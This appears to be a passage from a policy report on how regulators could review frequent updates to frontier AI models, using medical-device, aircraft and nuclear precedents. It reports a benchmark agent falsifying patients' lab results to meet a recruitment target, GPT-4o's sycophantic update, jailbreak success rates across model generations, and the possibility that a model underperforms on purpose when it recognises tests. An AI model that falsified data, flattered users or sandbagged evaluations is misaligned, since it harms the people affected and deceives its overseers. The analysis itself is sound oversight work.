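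A faster schedule needs more people than in the earlier staffing illustration. Suppose one person spends two days on access, three spend five days on capability tests, two spend five days attacking the safeguards, three spend three days reading, and two spend two days on the decision. Each review would then take 40 person-days instead of the earlier 15. Fifty of these and the ten full reviews would take 3,200 person-days a year, which would require about 15 reviewers instead of nine. The six extra reviewers would cost roughly $2 million a year, but the agency would still need fewer than half the reviewers required to give every model a full review.

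Three weeks is a reasonable wait for a new model when a developer releases one every few months, but it is much too long for routine changes. A developer that updated its model every week would have three more updates waiting by the time reviewers cleared the first.

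## Approving a plan of updates in advance

A regulator can avoid this queue by reviewing a developer's plans before the updates exist. The FDA does this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the changes it expects to make later. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

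### What goes into a plan

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The methods include pass marks that the manufacturer sets in advance, according to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

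StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains that a plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and that anything outside the plan still goes to the FDA. This leaves less to the manufacturer's judgement than the nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, leaves to an operator, who applies general criteria to each change as it arises. Under a plan, the FDA has seen the type of change and the pass mark before the work begins.

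Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has had an update of this kind. The FDA authorised version 1, which used only the scans, in 2024. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 when that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 1 detected 34 of the 83 and gave 29 false alarms, while version 2 detected 37 and gave 26. The plan required evidence that neither measure of accuracy had fallen by ten percentage points or more, and version 2 met that requirement easily.

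Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer, and they tested version 2 on the same patients used to validate version 1, so the result is not independent evidence. The ten-point margin is also questionable, because the plan based it on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1, which had detected 41% of cases (95% confidence interval 31% to 52%). A smaller original study would have had a wider interval, which would have justified an even larger drop in the detection rate.

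### Use so far

The FDA authorised the first plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to do so, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Plans are still fairly uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found them in the public summaries of 28 (17%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, though radiology devices were less likely than others to have a plan (12% against 30%).

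The total is low partly because of timing. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and took a median of 162 days to review an AI device that year, so most of these manufacturers had applied before the guidance was final. They have good reason to use plans in future, since a plan that covers even one update could save months.

The study counted plans only at authorisation, so it can't show how many updates manufacturers made under them or how many of those updates caused harm. It cites an earlier review, which found that nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were described as having abilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared. If manufacturers exceed their clearances that often, a regulator can't rely on them to follow a plan without inspecting them.

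Nearly all of this experience is with narrow programs like Fibresolve. MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) identifies one exception, UpDoc, a closely supervised product that the FDA cleared in December 2025.

### When someone else changes the model

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and doesn't address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it discusses. One of its 26 questions is which changes a manufacturer would only have to document in its own quality system. Under the strictest option, the FDA would have to authorise a change before the manufacturer made it, according to Arnold & Porter's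 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Predetermined plans are one option between these two.

Question 24 concerns devices built on another company's foundation model. Suppose a hospital tool sends its questions to a general-purpose model over the internet. If the developer updates that model, the tool may behave differently. The tool's manufacturer has made no change, so nothing prompts it to run the tests in its plan.

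Covington reports that the FDA is asking about contracts and technical controls as ways to detect and respond to such updates. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate for advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version. In 2024 it also suggested rerunning a performance test every night. This test would reveal a large change in measured performance within a day, but not a change in anything it doesn't measure.

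The FDA has also proposed that foundation model developers voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including any commitment to announce updates. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their applications. The paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Even with such a file, the FDA would evaluate the finished device, not the underlying model. A frontier developer's change plan could help fill this gap by requiring notice to customers as well as to the regulator.

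The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps manufacturers through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Monitoring can do this only if it is carried out, and drug companies had fulfilled less than a third of their follow-up commitments after five years. Lenz (2026) adds in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA's device centre has endorsed this approach before but been reluctant to use it in practice.

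Lenz also criticises the paper for not explaining how manufacturers should set their pass marks. She points out that current rules require new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change. A plan therefore needs some tests that run on a fixed schedule.

### A draft plan for a frontier model

The plan below is an illustration for a model that the developer hosts, and all its numbers are invented. As in the earlier comparison, the reviewed model solved 40% of the hacking tasks, and its safeguards seemed adequate for scores up to 43%.

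| Part of the plan | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Training to correct factual errors, improve tone or add languages; prompt edits that give the model no new permissions; faster software; stronger safeguards |
| Changes that still need review | New tools, longer run time, wider access, distilled versions, release of the weights, and training that rewards the model for solving hard technical problems |
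| Score limits | For hacking, a 95% upper bound below 43% without safeguards; separate limits for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |
| Safeguards | No filter removed; at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests blocked; every known jailbreak retested |
| Tests before each update | The same tasks for the update and the reviewed model, including some new tasks that the regulator supplies |
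| Tests by the calendar | Open-ended testing by an outside evaluator every month, whether or not the model has changed |
| Notice | Results, including failed attempts, to the regulator two working days before release; notice to customers at the same time |
| End of the permission | A released version exceeds a limit, a serious incident occurs, a new jailbreak defeats the safeguards, the developer withholds results, or six months pass |

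The developer could release a stronger safeguard immediately and provide the test results later. Any other update that failed a test would go to the regulator for review. If the permission ended, the developer would have to submit every later change, and the regulator could tell it to restore an earlier version.

Under a plan like Fibresolve's, a device manufacturer has to show that its product hasn't become worse. A frontier developer would instead have to show that its model hasn't become better at something dangerous. This is harder to meet, because developers want better models, and training that improves a model's general reasoning will often improve its hacking too. The plan would therefore be most useful for maintenance, and a developer would still need a review for the upgrades it most wants to sell.

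For maintenance updates, the tests could be fairly small. The two versions of Fibresolve gave the same answer for 96.7% of patients. If an updated AI model and the reviewed one disagreed on 5% of hacking tasks, the developer would need about 345 shared tasks to rule out a three-point rise, compared with 1,375 at 20% disagreement. If each task took an hour and fifty ran at a time, the run would take about seven hours. The developer would probably need more tasks than this, because a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so even two runs of the same version will disagree on some tasks.

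The plan has to include failed attempts because frequent testing gives a developer many chances to pass by luck. An update whose true score is exactly 43% has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tried ten such variants and the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed.

Approving a plan in advance would save the regulator a lot of time. A developer that updates one model every week makes 52 updates a year. If each expedited review takes 40 person-days, reviewing them all would take 2,080 person-days, the work of more than nine reviewers. If reviewers instead spent 20 person-days on each six-month permission and 10 on each of six spot checks a year, the total would be 100 person-days a year.

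A change plan would allow rules that fit a particular developer's models, as California's SB 53 does, but the regulator would have to agree to them.

### Abilities that nobody listed

The main objection is that a plan can only cover changes that someone foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses a proposal to bring such plans into EU device law, observes that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model. A developer can predict fairly well what adding a patient's age to a lung diagnosis might do, but it is much harder to predict everything a model might learn from a large new set of technical documents, even if the developer collected them only to improve its answers to customers' questions.

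A defender of the plan can reply that limits on measured results don't depend on predicting causes. If the documents make the model better at hacking, its score will rise and the update will fail, even if nobody can explain why. This is a good reason to limit scores as well as list the permitted changes, because a list alone would let through any harmless-sounding change with a dangerous effect.

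But the reply works only for dangers that the tests measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users could have met every limit in the draft plan, and adding a test for flattery afterwards wouldn't catch a different unexpected problem.

An unchanged score can also hide a new ability. Suppose an updated model fails ten easy hacking tasks that the reviewed model solved, and solves ten hard ones that no earlier version could. Its total score is the same, but it may now be able to complete a kind of attack that earlier versions couldn't. Reviewers should therefore look at any hard tasks a model solves for the first time, as well as its total score.

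Frequent updates also make weak elicitation more likely, because testers who have only a day for each one won't have time to find the best prompts and tools. A model might also more easily recognise tests that change little from week to week, and deliberately do badly on them. In either case, the model could score below the limit even when it is more dangerous than the limit allows.

The monthly open-ended testing is meant to find what the fixed tests miss, but it takes skilled people several days, so it can't be done before every weekly update. An unlisted ability could therefore be in public use for a month or more. That may be tolerable for a flaw in tone or accuracy, but it could be far too long for help with a biological weapon, and restoring the earlier version wouldn't erase what users had already learned.

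The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the permitted training narrow. A plan that allowed "general improvements" within the score limits would rely entirely on the tests, and a developer that wants that much freedom should use the expedited track. It makes sense to begin with prompt edits, faster software and small amounts of training for specific purposes. The regulator could then add a type of training once the monthly tests had repeatedly found nothing that the pre-release tests had missed.

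## How small changes added up in medical devices, aircraft and AI models

The draft plan above compares every update with the last fully reviewed model, so a series of small gains can't push a measured score past its limit. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft have often judged each change by itself. For an AI model, *cumulative change* is the total difference between the current model and the last fully reviewed one. If reviewers look only at the latest update, that difference can become large without anyone assessing it.

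### Heart devices

Premarket approval is the FDA's strictest route for medical devices, including pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The manufacturer must submit clinical data showing that the device is safe and effective. After approval, it can change the device by filing *supplements* to the original approval, and these may not require new clinical tests.

In *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) reviewed FDA records from 1979 to 2012. They found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements. Half of the originals had at least 50 supplements, and the median approval stayed active for 15 years. Many supplements dealt only with manufacturing, but 37% changed the device's design, an average of about 28 design changes per original.

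The researchers looked more closely at "180-day" supplements, which often involve significant design changes. Only 15 of the 64 that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2012 (23%) included new clinical data. A patient who got a new pacemaker model in those years might therefore have been relying on clinical trials of a much older one. Rome and colleagues warned that minor changes "may accumulate over time" into a substantially different device (Healio, 2014). One of their examples was the Riata, a wire that St. Jude Medical made to connect a defibrillator to the heart.

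The study is good evidence that cumulative change is normal in heart devices, but it doesn't show how often the changes do harm. It didn't compare the failure rates of heavily modified devices and little-changed ones. The FDA reviewed the supplements, laboratory tests can answer many questions about a new battery or casing, and some changes make a device safer.

The pattern also appears in other types of device and in more recent approvals. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counted 10,776 supplements to the 373 high-risk devices that the FDA first approved between 2008 and 2019, an average of 29 each. One cardiovascular device had 307. About two-thirds of the supplements were 30-day notices or their 135-day equivalent, which manufacturers use for changes in production. Only 132, or 1.2%, were "panel-track" supplements, the category for the largest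 changes.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

Supplements at least start from a device supported by clinical data. The ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, went through the FDA's lighter clearance process, so its manufacturer only had to show that it was substantially equivalent to earlier devices. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced those devices back through their predecessors and found 95 different ones.

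A manufacturer can also claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices. Suppose a new artificial hip has a cup like one predecessor's and a ball like another's. Both comparisons could be accurate even though nobody knows how that cup wears against that ball inside a patient.

The long ancestry is not reassuring. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* reports that some of the earlier devices manufacturers use for these comparisons are no longer in use because they worked badly in patients.

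The researchers, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, concluded that the ASR itself was "never shown to be safe and effective". After nine months, Australia's joint registry showed that patients with an ASR needed repeat surgery more often than patients with conventional hips, and the gap then widened sharply. The researchers thought a clinical trial might have revealed this. That seems plausible because the problem appeared so early, though a small trial could have missed it.

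Moving such implants to the stricter route, premarket approval, wouldn't guarantee a good trial either. Redberg told UCSF (2013), her university, that even this route doesn't always involve a randomised trial. An AI regulator would have the same problem if its "full review" weren't thorough.

### How a modified aircraft gets approved

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft's design by issuing a *type certificate*. A manufacturer that modifies the design can usually apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967. Boeing applied in June 2012 to amend the same certificate for the 737 MAX, the fourth generation, and the FAA issued the amended certificate in March 2017.

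Design standards had become stricter over those fifty years. The *changed product rule*, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which standards a modified aircraft has to meet. In general, the changed parts and any areas they affect must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer can use older standards in any of these cases:

- The change isn't significant.
- The change doesn't affect the area in question.
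- Meeting the newest standard would add little to safety, or would be impractical.

The MAX therefore had to meet a mixture of standards from 1967, 2012 and the years between. Parts of the aircraft that the changes didn't affect needed no new assessment. This is sensible up to a point, because a part with decades of safe service may be more trustworthy than a new one, but someone has to decide which parts a change affects.

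A "substantial" change to an aircraft requires a new certificate. The FAA's guidance on what counts as substantial mainly covered large structural alterations and left out changes to software or to pilots' work.

### The software that grew

The Boeing 737 MAX had new engines, a modified structure and a new software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS's role expanded. A former head of the US accident investigation board chaired the review team, whose 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities.

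Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might not otherwise have met the FAA's handling requirements. Test flights then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. The chair wrote that MCAS had gone from a "relatively benign system" to a much more aggressive one.

Boeing didn't consistently update its safety assessments when it changed MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. Nobody adequately rechecked the assumptions behind the original design, or worked out how much the new version might add to the pilots' workload. Boeing also did most of its risk analysis one change or subsystem at a time, and never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete function.

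One of the assumptions was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would have moved only about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, but about 2.2 degrees if the pilot took eight. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance, and the review team found no studies to support it. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to deal with abnormal events.

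A separate check of how the aircraft handled with the stabilizer in the wrong position used three seconds of movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would have moved 0.81 degrees in that time.

The changed product rule also limited the review to "change and areas affected by the change", which left out the sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on these sensors, but they were the same as on the previous 737 and none of the changes affected them. A false reading that had been a nuisance on the older aircraft could now make the software push the nose down. Reviewers therefore needed to know which parts of the aircraft could affect MCAS, as well as which parts it would affect.

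A Lion Air MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Preliminary evidence indicated that both involved an interaction between the sensors and MCAS. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days after the second crash.

### What the reviewers found and what changed

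The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups had each received only parts of the information about it. MCAS had also been removed from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training wasn't fully aware of it.

The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The review team accepted that delegation can be safe with proper oversight, but concluded that the FAA might have had too few specialists on the project. It also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. The team believed that fully informed FAA staff would probably have required a formal analysis of MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface on the tail that pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

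On the central question of whether the MAX needed a new certificate, the review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules as they stood, and that FAA staff had no doubt about the answer. The team judged the changed product rule effective for discrete changes but inadequate for "cumulative effects", so stricter compliance with it would not have solved the problem. The German broadcaster DW summed up the review as finding that the FAA had failed to apply its own rules, which is true of only some rules. For example, Boeing didn't identify MCAS as something that had to meet the standard for equipment used by pilots, and nobody assessed it against that standard.

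Members of the team recommended that regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. They also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards, and a way to keep the FAA informed as a design changes during certification. The recommendations came from individual members because the FAA hadn't asked the team for a consensus.

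The aircraft also had to change. The FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its use of a single angle sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabilizer. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the agency set up an independent team of safety, systems and flight test experts to evaluate the redesigned software. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to reconsider its approach to changed products.

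### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had much less time to notice a problem when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update often includes many small changes to the training process. Staff test the changes separately, combine them in one model, and then evaluate that model for release.

The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too agreeable. It flattered users, and it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

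During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

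An example with invented numbers shows how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose an honest answer gets 9 points from the main signal and 5 from user approval, while a flattering answer gets 7 and 9.

| Weight on main signal / user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% (before the changes) | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 70% / 30% (either change alone) | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 60% / 40% (both changes) | 7.4 | 7.8 |

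A developer that tested either change alone would see the honest answer win. With both changes, training would favour flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

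The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its process:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality can block a launch, even if user tests look good and nobody can measure the problem precisely.
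- Sycophancy tests become part of the checks before release.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The last change was a response to another mistake. OpenAI had expected a "fairly subtle update" and so hadn't announced it proactively. Under a tiered system, a developer with that expectation would presumably have put the update on the lightest track.

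This account comes only from OpenAI, which describes the combined-changes explanation as an early assessment. The company's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), put more blame on short-term user feedback. The two explanations are compatible, but outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely despite its promises of "rigorous measurement".

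### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

The hip implant and MCAS reached the public without an adequate test of the whole product. OpenAI did test its whole product but missed the fault because none of its tests covered it. Repeating full review would have helped only if it included such a test.

The heart devices changed over decades, while MCAS took on a larger role within one certification project. The GPT-4o changes arrived together in a single update, so a regulator counting updates would have counted only one. At San Onofre, by contrast, a single large replacement went wrong.

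OpenAI could undo its mistake in about a day, and airlines could at least stop flying the 737 MAX, but a patient with a faulty hip implant needs another operation.

People studied these cases because something had gone wrong or, with the heart devices, because they suspected it might. The cases show how small changes can add up to a dangerous product, but not how often that happens. The chair of the MAX review noted that airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, so the FAA's process had worked well most of the time. To estimate how often AI models get worse, researchers have to pick the models before they know the results.

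### Comparing successive AI models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 run the same tests on successive versions of a model. They compare major versions, which differ from each other more than consecutive weekly updates would, and they measure behaviour or resistance to misuse. None tracks the growth of a dangerous ability such as hacking.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents break rules to meet a performance target. Each of its 40 scenarios had one version that ordered the agent to reach the target and another that only made the target seem important. A panel of AI models judged the agents' conduct. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients on file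 so that they would qualify.

In a comparison of nine models with their predecessors, the rate of serious misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four. Only two of the changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. But in three other families (GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro), the average severity of the misconduct clearly fell.

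Two of the nine successors showed a clear increase in misconduct. The nine pairs weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%. The scenarios were artificial, and no person checked the AI judges' scores. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a successor is at least as safe as the model it replaces.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested how well models resist misuse. Professional testers wrote 726 prompts that tried to get harmful answers about illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour, half with text only and half with an image. The researchers gave the same prompts to two generations of four model families and collected 82,256 human ratings of the answers. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

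| Older model → newer model | All prompts | With an image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 9% → 27% | 30% → 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5% → 19% | 12% → 20% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 62% → 55% | 61% → 50% | 63% → 60% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 39% → 34% | 47% → 35% | 31% → 33% |

A reviewer who used only the text prompts would have concluded that GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o, even though attacks with images succeeded three times as often on GPT-5. The same reviewer would have missed an improvement in the Qwen models.

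The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright much less often, so some of the rise in successful attacks may be a side effect of making the models more willing to help. The figures above come from the paper's appendix and are somewhat uncertain, because the main text gives different numbers for some of the older models and different groups of people rated the two generations.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), by contrast, found that newer models tended to commit fewer safety violations when controlling a robotic health attendant, and that release date mattered more than model size. The trend covers models from many developers, so some model families could still have gotten worse from one version to the next.

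Safety can also get worse and then recover. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used an automated search for attacks on Google's open Gemma models. The attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Three runs per model were too few to establish statistical significance, though Gemma 3 did worst every time.

Attacks that worked on one model generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Gemma 4 would have blocked nearly all the attacks found on its predecessors, but a new search still found attacks that worked on it, especially for producing misinformation. A light review that relies on retrying old jailbreaks can therefore miss new ones, so reviewers have to look for those as well.

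A bad version in the middle of a series is easy to miss. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often models write code that works and how often the code is also secure. When each model had 50 attempts at a task, the gap for the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families widened at the middle version and later narrowed. Comparing only the first and newest versions would have shown only the narrowing. Meanwhile, developers could have been putting the middle version's insecure code into their products.

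## How to keep account of cumulative change

Suppose a developer updates a model every month, and the regulator lets each update score up to two points above its predecessor on a hacking test. After a year, the model could score 24 points above the last fully reviewed version, even though every update followed the rule. Comparing each update with the fully reviewed version instead would cap the total increase at two points, however many updates there are.

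The chance of missing a danger can also grow with the number of updates. Suppose each of the twelve updates brings a material rise in danger, and light review has a 5% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through. If the misses all come from a single gap in the test, the chance of any miss is only 5%, but a miss would let all twelve through.

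### A fixed point of comparison

The simplest remedy is to compare every update with the last fully reviewed model, as in the draft change plan. This also gives reviewers more than one chance to notice a rise. If they compare each update only with its predecessor, a rise they miss in March becomes part of the baseline for April.

In the earlier comparison on 495 shared tasks, which has to rule out a five-point rise, an update that is truly two points better than its reference passes about 44% of the time. With a moving reference, each further two-point step has the same 44% chance. With a fixed reference, the model is four points up after the second step, where it passes 13% of the time, and six points up after the third, where it passes 2% of the time.

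Drug researchers call a similar drift *bio-creep*. Each new treatment only has to be nearly as good as the last, so quality can slip a little each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for medical AI programs whose manufacturers may propose any update. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that compared each update with the current version or the first approved one but didn't limit errors over a long series of tests. Rules that limited bad approvals over the whole series controlled bio-creep and rejected few additional good updates.

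A fixed reference alone is not enough, because a developer that submits enough updates may get a bad one through by luck. A crude solution is to divide one allowance for error among all the tests. If a developer plans twelve updates before the next full review, each test can have a 0.42% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit, which keeps the total chance of a wrong pass at or below 5%. Each comparison would then need about 970 tasks instead of 495.

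A fixed reference can be too lenient for safeguards. Suppose a filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests at full review, and the developer later improved it to 99.9%. The next update could fall back to 99% and still match the reviewed model, but ten times as many dangerous requests would get through as before the update. A regulator should compare an update's safeguards with those of both the current version and the reviewed one.

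The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), its guidance on modified devices, uses a partly fixed reference. According to a law firm's summary, AGG's *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a manufacturer should compare the modified device with the version in its most recent clearance and assess multiple changes both separately and together. This stops small changes from accumulating unnoticed between clearances. But each clearance moves the reference forward, so a long chain like the ASR hip's can still form. An AI regulator should move the reference only after full review.

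That guidance excludes software, which FDA covers in a companion document, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). RAPS reported that under the draft version, a manufacturer would probably not need a new clearance to return software to its most recently cleared version. The same rule would be risky for AI, because restoring an old model also restores its weaknesses. If Anthropic restored the original Fable 5 without the new classifier, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found would presumably work again.

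Politics also limits how strictly a regulator can count changes. In 2011, the FDA tried to update its guidance on changes to medical devices, and manufacturers claimed that the number of submissions would grow exponentially. Congress withdrew the new guidance the next year, which the law firm Sidley (2017) calls extraordinary. A regulator that sent every small AI update back for full review might provoke a similar reaction.

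### A budget for total change

Some changes, such as wider access, don't show up in a capability score. For these, the regulator can set a limit on the total change since full review. Each change counts toward the limit, and a change that would push the total over it needs a new review.

Nuclear operators already keep an account of this kind. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC asks an operator that wants to change its plant to list every earlier change that it has submitted for approval but not yet built into its risk model. For each one, the operator gives the calculated effect on risk, the equipment and procedures involved, any non-numerical arguments, any compensating measures and the results of monitoring. If the plant's risk is close to the NRC's limits, the operator should also explain how earlier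 changes have affected the trend in risk.

Keeping account matters because a plant can reach the limit through changes that are each individually acceptable. A plant that starts with a core damage frequency of 40 in a million could make twelve changes that each add 5 in a million. It would then be at 100 in a million, where the NRC normally stops considering changes of that size.

An operator's list leaves out changes that 10 CFR 50.59 allows the operator to make without approval. Those changes should still appear in the plant's risk model, which is supposed to reflect the plant as it is. The NRC concedes that combined effects are sometimes hard to model.

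An AI regulator would have to compound percentage increases rather than add them. If twelve changes each let through 10% more dangerous requests than before, the number would more than triple (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), but adding the percentages would give only slightly more than double. In the invented account below, the regulator allows the hacking score to rise by up to three points from its level at full review, and the number of dangerous requests that get through to no more than double.

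| Version | Change | Hacking score, compared with 2.0 | Dangerous requests getting through, compared with 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Full review | – | – |
| 2.1 | Training to improve tone | +1 point | Same |
| 2.2 | Slightly weaker filter | +1 point | 1.4 times |
| 2.3 | Access for more customers | +1 point | 2.1 times |

The weaker filter multiplies the requests that get through by 1.4, and the wider access multiplies them by 1.5. Either change alone would be within the limit, but together they exceed it, so the developer needs a new review before it opens version 2.3 to more customers.

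A budget works badly if the regulator calculates the total by adding up many small measurements, because their errors accumulate. Suppose each monthly comparison uses fresh tasks and has a standard error of two points. The sum of twelve has a standard error of about seven points (2 × √12), while one direct comparison between the first and last versions has a standard error of two. The regulator should therefore measure the total directly wherever a test allows it, and add up the smaller measurements only where none does.

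### A public record of each model's descent

Outsiders could check the account if the developer published it. Each entry would list the model's immediate parent, its last fully reviewed ancestor and the changes since that ancestor. The entry for a distilled model would also list the model whose outputs were used to train it. Anyone could then see that a model was, say, thirty versions removed from its last fully reviewed ancestor.

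The EU Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, requires part of such a record. A developer's Model Report must describe how the model differs from others the developer has put on the market, and each updated report needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. But these reports go to the AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

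Some secrecy is reasonable, because if a developer publicly noted that it had weakened a particular filter, attackers would know where to look. The developer could publish the totals and the dates of full reviews, and give the details to the regulator. A record would still omit any change the developer failed to declare, which is another reason for inspectors to check internal logs.

### Full review at intervals

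None of these methods can detect an ability that nobody tests for. A model therefore needs full review from time to time, even if its measured totals are low. Suppose a dangerous ability is equally likely to appear at any time, and only full review finds it. The ability would be in use for three months on average before reviewers found it if full reviews took place every six months, and for six months if they took place yearly.

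The regulator can set the interval between reviews by time or by number of updates. Six months might include one update from one developer and 26 from another. A limit of twelve updates would count a small prompt edit the same as a major round of training. It makes sense to use both limits and review the model when it reaches either one.

If ten models each had a full review every six months, at 120 person-days per review, the agency would need about eleven reviewers for these reviews alone. It could save some of that time by reusing earlier results that still apply.

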